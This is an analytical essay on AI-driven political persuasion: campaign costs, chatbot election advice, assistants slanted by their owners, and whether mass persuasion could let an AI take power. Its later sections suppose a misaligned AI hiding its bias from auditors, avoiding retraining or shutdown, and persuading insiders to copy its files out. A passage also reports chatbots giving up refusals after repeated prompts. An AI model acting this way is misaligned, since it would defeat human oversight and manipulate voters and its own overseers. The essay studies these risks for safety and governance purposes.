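Although reach varies a lot, a persuader can't easily increase it. Messages that reach more people may also be less persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) compared video advertisements' view counts with results from randomised tests, in which some people watched the advertisement and others a placebo. The advertisements with more views did less to make people want to buy the product. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, the media research group Harmony Labs tested videos on Facebook and found that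 the most viral were not always the most persuasive. A campaign that chooses its videos by the number of views may be choosing weaker ones, though they would have to be many times weaker to cancel out a hundredfold gain in audience.

### A formula for a population

Zaller's two steps, receiving and accepting, extend to a whole population if fading and opposition come in as well:

lasting change = people contacted × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts − what opponents undo

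The effect per person is the change, among people who engage, in the share who take the persuader's side. Doubling any one of the four terms doubles their product, but some have more room to grow than others. If 1% of people engage, that share could in principle rise a hundredfold. If a conversation wins over 13 people in 100, even a perfect persuader could do only about eight times better. If 40% of the effect lasts, making all of it last would multiply the total by 2.5.

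The terms also affect each other. People who answer a political message differ from people who ignore it, and many may already agree with the sender, so an effect measured on a paid panel may not apply to those who answer.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues put prices on the first two terms. They used the effect from their first immigration trial, in which both the chatbot and the teacher's video raised support for lower college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. They counted those 5 people in every 100 as persuaded voters, although someone who changes their mind about college fees may not change their vote.

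They assumed that an unskippable YouTube advertisement costs $50 per 1,000 showings, as campaign practitioners reported from 2024. They also assumed that an advertisement in the real world keeps only 1% of its effect in surveys, the lowest guess among their 12 experts. The lasting effect is then 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 showings, at a cost of $100.

For chatbots, they recruited people in three ways and recorded what each conversation cost. At a 5-point effect, one persuaded voter takes 20 conversations.

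| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, $1 offered | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey-takers on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the money went to getting people to talk to it, so cheaper AI would barely lower these prices.

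The chatbots' advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' decision to cut the advertisement's effect by 99% and leave the chatbot's unchanged. They acknowledged that Prolific users seem more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the median expert's guess, instead of 1%, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be seven to ten times as expensive. In Google's own data, 1,000 showings cost $2.70 to $8.10, which would make advertisements cheaper still. However, the earlier estimate of about 6 votes per $1,000 of television advertising works out at $167 a vote, so the 99% cut may be roughly right for advertisements about candidates.

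Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots would be harder to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, which would yield 5,500 persuaded voters if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid offer and 73 of them (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Showing the same offer to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A national campaign could easily afford the $4 million or so this would cost at the trial's prices, but it would run out of people willing to chat long before it ran out of money. The estimate of 57,000 may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors.

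Their figure for advertising isn't obviously larger, though. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. Advertising scales better only if campaigns can repeat this every month on several channels, or if the 1% assumption is too low. At 14%, the same advertisements would persuade about 294,000 people.

### Text conversations in the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns tried a similar approach by text message. A person usually writes the first text, and a chatbot loaded with the campaign's material takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Vector Political, which sells this service, had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations by the end of October. About 1.2% of the texts led to a conversation, close to the 0.9% on Meta.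 KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) put the firm's July count at 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8% to 1.2%.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, also said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5–2% of the people contacted would have long exchanges, so the firm's "conversations" probably mean more than a single reply. The figures come from the firm, which sells the service. Some people may also get more than one text, so the number of texts can exceed the number of people contacted.

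Text does better than AI phone calls did. In 2024, the AI company Civox made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes for Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio. Diemer said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing the voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

Even so, Americans already received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). AI removes the shortage of volunteers to answer replies, but it doesn't make people more willing to receive texts. If every campaign uses AI, reply rates could well fall, much as phone banks declined when people gave up their landlines.

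Vector's figures can go into the formula with the effect Chen and colleagues measured. The result is only illustrative, because the numbers come from different settings and the last row is invented.

| Term | Figure | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted (counting each text as one person) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1.2% | 35,000 |
| Effect per person | 13 points | 4,550 |
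| Share that lasts a month | 5 of the 13 points | 1,750 |
| Opponents undo half | −875 | 875 |

Without any opposition, 3 million texts would leave about 1,750 people with a changed view on a policy, or one for every 1,700 texts. The number would be smaller for a presidential candidate. The chatbots in the American election experiment shifted stated votes by 1.4 or 2.1 points. At that rate, the same texts would change the stated votes of about 500 to 700 people before the effect faded.

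A chatbot twice as persuasive would win over another 1,750 people. If the share of people who talk to it rose from 1.2% to 5%, the total would reach 7,500. If the chatbot permanently convinced everyone it talked to, it would win over only 35,000, about 1% of those contacted. That could decide a close state if all the texts went there, but it would not noticeably shift opinion across a country.

### Voters who go to a chatbot themselves

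A persuader doesn't have to pay to recruit people who already ask ChatGPT about their ballot. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using chatbots for information about the elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was accurate. Two in five of them, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

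Eight percent of the country's roughly 260 million adults is about 21 million people, around 600 times the number of conversations Vector reported. But chatbots remain a minor source of political information for most people. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), only 1% of adults said a chatbot had been their main source for the election results, compared with 29% for television. In August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did, according to Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025).

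The UK AI Security Institute found a higher figure in an earlier survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32%, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. Different questions could explain much of the gap between the countries, because "relevant to their choice" may cover more than "election information".

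Chatbots recommended a candidate more often when users had described their own views. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* (2026), a newspaper report in Arabic, describes a study in which Yale researchers watched about 2,500 people talk to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini during October. The participants used chatbots at least weekly and lived in 35 states with Senate races. Some 36% of them asked for help in choosing a candidate. When they asked without describing their views, only Grok regularly recommended anyone, in 14% of conversations. Once they had shared their views, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

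A Princeton audit, described in CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), found far fewer recommendations. Researchers used the accounts of ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races to ask fixed questions, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. About a week afterwards, when asked whom the person should have voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the election being over or from the past tense of the question.

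The gap between 79% and less than 1% is most likely because the Princeton questions had no follow-ups, while people in the Yale study could keep talking. Follow-ups also made a difference in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), where reporters posed as three different New York voters. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates at first, but all except Gemini produced lists after two or three prompts. Writing that the voter was "in a hurry" was enough to get past most refusals.

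None of these studies measured whether the advice changed anyone's vote. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when it could use its memory of them, although after the election this lean could have been chance (0.08 of a standard deviation, p = 0.07). An assistant that matches candidates to what people already believe will mostly confirm their choices. Chatbot advice may matter more in minor races. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for contests with little news coverage, and voters who know little about the candidates are the easiest to persuade.

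### Assistants that already have an audience

Most of the money in the cost model is spent on getting people's attention, which a company that runs a popular assistant already has. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and about half of American adults now use chatbots. If such a company set its assistant to favour one side, each extra conversation would cost it a few cents at most. The assistant would engage everyone who asked it a relevant question, rather than the 1% of people who engage when a stranger texts them.

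David Rand, who helped run the persuasion experiments, told reporters that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale" (quoted by Wilkins in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*). Hackenburg and his colleagues, who also ran persuasion experiments, warned of a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, gave Elon Musk's Grok as an example of a chatbot built to reflect its owner's views. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reported that chatbots' answers about elections are sensitive to steering.

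The Princeton audit gives an idea of how quickly ChatGPT's answers can change for everyone. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, but a week after the election none did. That change was probably harmless, but a company could make a harmful one just as quickly.

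Outsiders can also reach some of this audience. Campaigns have begun to write web pages so that chatbots will find and repeat them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. A chatbot's answer about a candidate may then reflect "who worked hardest to get into it", as Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told NPR. But the campaign can't control the rest of the answer, and its opponents can use the same technique.

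A company that controls an assistant still doesn't control an audience for politics. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October 2026 and found that only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. To reach the rest, a company would have to bring up politics uninvited, which users would notice, or slant answers about other things. The effect of slanting is largely unknown, because the big experiments tested chatbots with open instructions to persuade people on a stated issue. A subtle slant presumably has a weaker effect per conversation, but a company could keep it up for years with the same users. Chen and colleagues tested only one conversation per participant and expected chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. They counted long-term use as an expense for a campaign, but it costs nothing extra for a company whose customers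 come back every day.

A slant would also have to stay hidden. The Princeton researchers needed fewer than 170 volunteers to detect small differences in ChatGPT's answers. They had two other AI models rate the answers for bias, which works only if those models aren't slanted the same way.

### The cost of seeming biased

Being caught would matter, because people resist a chatbot they think is biased towards the opposing party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Beforehand, some saw a blank screen, while others read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam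 Altman with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw the blank screen. It fell by 0.86 points among those who read the strongest warning, which is 28% less (interval 16% to 40%). With the milder warning, the fall was 23% smaller than with the blank screen. About 34% of people who saw the blank screen gave up the belief altogether, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning.

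The true reduction may be larger than 28%. The researchers selected people who held a mistaken view, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without talking to ChatGPT. Everyone in the experiment talked to it, so the experiment couldn't measure this drift. If drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed 34% of the real effect. But people read the warning moments before the conversation, and a claim they had heard on the news weeks earlier might have less effect.

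The warned participants wrote and argued more, but they trusted chatbots slightly less and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A reputation for bias would therefore lower the share of people who engage as well as the effect on each person. Opponents could easily create that reputation, since one accusation on the news can reach all of a chatbot's users at once, while the persuader has to win them over one by one.

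However, even the strongest warning left about 70% of the effect in place. The experiment also didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party. Partisans might trust such an assistant more, in which case an owner could lose the other side's voters and still be very good at getting its own side to act.

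## Whether the findings rule out takeover by mass persuasion

Neither the campaign experiments nor the scaling studies set out to test whether an AI could take power. People who cite them as reasons not to worry are adding several steps of their own. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Election campaigns change almost no votes, although skilled people run them with a great deal of money.
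2. A more capable AI would persuade only slightly better than a less capable one, because persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of model size.
3. So even a far more capable AI would change few people's minds.
4. To take power by persuading the public, an AI would have to change many people's minds.
5. So no AI can take power by persuading the public.

The experiments support the opening claim, but only for contests between familiar parties late in a general election. The rest of the argument assumes that an AI would work under the same conditions as those campaigns and could improve only by growing larger. The conclusion also rules out takeover by persuasion entirely, but experiments on voters could at most show that it is unlikely.

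### The sceptics' case

A better version of the argument starts from *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly supposed. He reasons that if believing others had usually harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening. In his view, communication survived because people check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

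On this account, mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against those checks, even with a captive audience. During the Korean War, Chinese captors controlled what American prisoners read and heard, and tried to convert them to communism. About 3,700 of the prisoners went home and 21 (about 0.6%) chose to stay. Others signed peace appeals or made broadcasts for their captors, but they were hungry and under threat.

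Mercier also separates beliefs that people act on from beliefs they only profess. Many Americans said they believed a 2016 rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle, but almost all the others did nothing beyond talking or posting.

Mercier applied similar reasoning to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. They argued that making false content easier to produce would change little, because demand limits how much of it people consume and supply already exceeds demand. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay concluded that fears about AI's effect on the 2024 elections had been overblown.

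An AI persuader would also face opposition. Other AI systems could answer its claims, and journalists, courts and election officials would have months or years to react. The researchers who tested AI against debaters suggest, in a passage Clark quotes, that cheap persuasion could help small charities, activists and public defenders compete with richer rivals.

To take over by mass persuasion, an AI would have to win over a large public, often against people's own interests, for a long time and in plain view, while capable opponents replied. An AI able to do all that could probably take power more easily in some other way.

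Mercier's account doesn't imply a fixed ceiling, though. The checks he describes are meant to let good arguments and reliable speakers through, which fits the finding that evidence from an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They should mainly stop false or harmful claims from a source that has earned no trust. An assistant that has correctly answered someone's questions about tax and medicine for three years has earned some trust, and could use it to pass off one important lie. None of the historical persuaders Mercier discusses had that kind of relationship with millions of people at once.

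### One side in control of the channel

The zero effect in the campaign trials comes from contests where both parties were already campaigning. It may not hold where one side controls what people hear, as in the parts of Russia that NTV didn't reach in 1999.

A misaligned AI would not begin with a monopoly, and sceptics expect rival AIs to keep it from getting one. To cancel its influence, rivals would have to be as persuasive and reach as many people. Suppose two assistants each move the people they talk to by 10 points, in opposite directions. If one talks to 30% of the public and the other to 20%, average opinion still moves 1 point towards the first assistant's side (10 × 0.30 − 10 × 0.20), compared with 3 points if it had no rival.

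Rival models would also have to be inclined to argue the other side. Developers train their models by similar methods on similar text, so several could share a fault that makes them push people in the same direction. Copies of a single model could do this without communicating, because each would lean the same way in its own conversations.

That uniformity would also make the lean easier to catch. If an auditor finds it in a few hundred conversations, it is probably in the rest too. An AI could hide the lean during audits, but only if it could reliably tell auditors from ordinary users.

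Rival AIs and independent auditors are therefore a real obstacle, but they depend on the choices of companies and governments. A country would have neither if one company supplied most people's assistant and nobody was allowed to inspect it.

### Skill beyond model size

The logarithmic curve describes how persuasiveness grows when developers enlarge a model and change little else. Better post-training and better instructions each raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute did, so developers can make an AI more persuasive without enlarging it.

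The experiments also exclude most of what a capable persuader would do. Researchers chose the issue, the side, the listener and the moment, leaving the AI to choose only the words. Outside an experiment, an AI could pick an issue on which few people have firm views, target influential people, or wait for a crisis. It could also do favours, pay people or forge documents. A curve fitted to short essays and chats about public policy can't predict how much these tactics would add.

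Sceptics can reply that the limit may lie in the listener. A perfect player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because skill beyond careful play gives no advantage, whereas a chess program can beat the world champion almost every time. The disagreement about superhuman persuasion is partly about whether persuasion is more like noughts and crosses or chess.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides evidence for both sides. The AI beat champion debaters, so the best people had not reached the limit of persuasion by text. But at human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters, so better wording may add little more.

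Those contests were single conversations of about 15 minutes on a fixed subject, which leaves less room for strategy than almost any real campaign. A campaign lasting years could choose its issues, allies and timing, so skill may matter more. Nobody has measured how much it matters in such campaigns, so the apparent limit on what better wording can achieve is weak evidence about them.

### How few votes decide an election

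The argument also assumes that small effects are harmless. In the United States, they can decide who becomes president. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the loser, so the number of voters who must switch is just over half the margin:

voters who must switch = margin / 2, rounded up to break a tie

Donald Trump carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in both 2016 and 2024, and in either year his opponent would have become president by winning all three. The margins below come from the official results.

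| Election | State | Margin (votes) | Voters who would have had to switch | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Michigan | 10,704 | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| 2016 | Wisconsin | 22,748 | 11,375 | 0.38% |
| 2016 | Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| 2024 | Michigan | 80,103 | 40,052 | 0.71% |
| 2024 | Wisconsin | 29,397 | 14,699 | 0.43% |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania | 120,266 | 60,134 | 0.85% |

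Reversing the 2016 result would have required 38,875 people in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to switch their votes, or about one in 360 of those who voted there. For 2024 the number is 114,885, or about one in 140. Winning over about 0.4% of voters in each of the three states would have been enough in 2016. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact is zero, but their confidence interval reaches 0.55 points, so they can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a presidential election.

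An AI working through conversations would have to reach a certain share of voters in each state:

share who must talk to the AI = share who must switch / effect of one conversation

In the experiment on the 2024 election, a chatbot changed the stated votes of 1.4 or 2.1 people in every 100, depending on the candidate. At those rates, reversing the 2016 result would have required 18% to 27% of voters to talk to the chatbot in Wisconsin, the hardest of the states that needed to flip. Reversing the 2024 result would have required 41% to 61% in Pennsylvania, the hardest of those needed that year. If 57% of the effect lasted until polling day, as happened over five weeks with opinions on college fees, the range for 2016 would rise to between 32% and 48%. The 2016 shares would double if the chatbot won over undecided people instead of the opponent's supporters, because winning over an undecided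 person changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

In October 2026, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. Even if a single company had run and slanted all of those chatbots, its effect would have been only between a sixth and a half of the 2016 margin. This estimate is probably too high, because the experiment's chatbot argued openly and at length for a candidate, and a hidden slant would probably have less effect. It also ignores opponents' efforts to persuade voters. Most elections for a national leader aren't as close as 2016, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones will be.

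### What would remain after winning

South Korea shows that narrowly winning an election does not give a president control of the country. In March 2022, Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency by 247,077 votes, or 0.73 percentage points. On 3 December 2024, he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and he gave way about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. He had lawful command of the army, but the people whose cooperation he needed did not give it.

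An AI that had helped a candidate win would need at least the following:

- a politician or party willing to act for it, and to go on doing so once in office with ambitions of their own
- enough of the legislature and courts to change the rules (amending the American constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states)
- soldiers, police and officials who would follow unlawful orders
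- a way to prevent its developer from retraining it or switching it off
- victory at the next election too, or the means to prevent one
- people to run the power stations, chip factories and data centres it depends on

The dependence on human workers could last a long time. Clark argued in the same newsletter that a true takeover requires an AI that no longer needs people. He cited an interview in which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought that AI systems could sustain themselves without human labour within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of that within 20 years below 10%. Until then, an AI that ruled by persuasion would have to keep persuading its workers, because most effects in the experiments faded within months.

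An AI could shorten the list by asking for things that voters and ministers can lawfully agree to, such as weaker oversight of AI companies, more computing power, or a role for itself in the administration. The process would be slow and visible, which would give opponents time, but there would be no single moment like Yoon's declaration for them to resist.

### A few people in the right places

Germany's experience in 1932 and 1933 also weakens the argument. The Nazi party won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932 and 33.1% that November. Two months later, President Paul von Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor, after the former chancellor Franz von Papen and a few others had persuaded him that they could keep Hitler under control. Mass persuasion had made the party too large to ignore, but a few people put it in power while its support was shrinking.

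A misaligned AI might need an engineer to copy its files to an outside server, an executive to overrule a safety team, or an official to sign an order. Average effects on thousands of voters are weak evidence of how such people would respond. A technique that doesn't move the average person may still work on one in a hundred, and the AI can approach people one at a time until it finds someone it can persuade.

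Secrecy is the main obstacle. Suppose that each person approached either agrees, reports the approach, or ignores it, and that one report ends the whole attempt. If the chance of agreeing is *p* and the chance of reporting is *q*, the chance of recruiting *k* people before anyone reports is:

chance of success = (*p* / (*p* + *q*))^*k*

The table uses invented values, with one person in a hundred agreeing.

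| Chance that a person reports | One recruit needed | Three needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.5% | almost nil |
| 1% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% | 39% |

With five reports for every recruit, even a small conspiracy nearly always fails. An AI that could predict who would keep quiet, or that started with requests too innocent to report, would be in the bottom row. None of the experiments measured either probability. Doing so would require testing people who have access to something valuable and know that helping is against the rules, which would be hard to do ethically.

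The few existing cases are anecdotes. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published transcripts of their conversations, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. As far as anyone knows, nobody had designed LaMDA to persuade him. From 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried to talk volunteers who had staked money on refusing into releasing him. He reported three successes in five games but kept the conversations secret, so others can't judge how he did it or whether it would work when the stakes were real. These cases show that text can sometimes change a person's beliefs or decisions a great deal, but they don't show how often this happens.

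### How institutions rate the risk

Governments and AI companies disagree about how seriously to take persuasion. Independent experts review the evidence for governments in the International AI Safety Report. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, this year's edition concludes that AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, and more so when the model has more computing power. It finds little evidence so far of large-scale manipulation. That is consistent with political chatbots reaching few people, but a slight slant in a popular assistant would also leave little evidence for reviewers to find.

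OpenAI's first set of rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), treated persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe and made it one of four tracked risks. The top threshold for persuasion, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest. A model at that level would have practically no ceiling on its ability to persuade.

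On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI also left persuasion off a second list of risks that need more research. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

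The announcement doesn't identify which test persuasion fails. Persuasion is measurable, since experiments now estimate its effects with narrow intervals. It may fail the last two tests, because propaganda is old and a misled public can usually change its mind later. A government that loses an election to AI propaganda can win the next one, so OpenAI's reasoning holds up in that case. But a takeover would be irremediable by definition. Whether persuasion belongs on the list therefore depends on whether it could lead to a takeover, which the criteria can't settle.

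Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Thezvi accepted that society has to respond but thought OpenAI still had its share of the responsibility. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, about this, and it recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category.

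OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The older framework is still OpenAI's main policy. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the older framework after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

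Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines it as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it, reasoning that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This is essentially the sceptics' argument that institutions would respond, used here to decide how much security is justified.

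Current models may already meet the first half of that definition, since one seven-minute conversation raised petition signing by nearly 20 percentage points. They don't reach the threshold because it also requires high stakes and severe harm. Google has tried to test manipulation where the stakes are high. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which researchers told AI models to manipulate participants' choices about investments and dietary supplements. The models did worst on health, and success in one field didn't predict success in another. A single score for persuasiveness may therefore be misleading evidence for or against a ceiling. King also notes that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

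In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assessed manipulation separately, including through tests by outsiders. The summary quoted by thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, doesn't list manipulation among the thresholds that Google couldn't rule out the model approaching. The three it lists concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the stealth and situational awareness that would help a model evade human oversight.

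Google's and OpenAI's rules for manipulation don't quite fit the takeover scenario. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm done by people who use its models, and OpenAI's examples also involve people using a model. Both companies cover models that act on their own under separate headings, which address deception, stealth and evading control but set no threshold for persuading people. Google's framework extends some of those checks to risky internal use. OpenAI's preferred remedy for manipulation, monitoring after release, would come too late if the first person a model persuaded were one of the engineers testing it.
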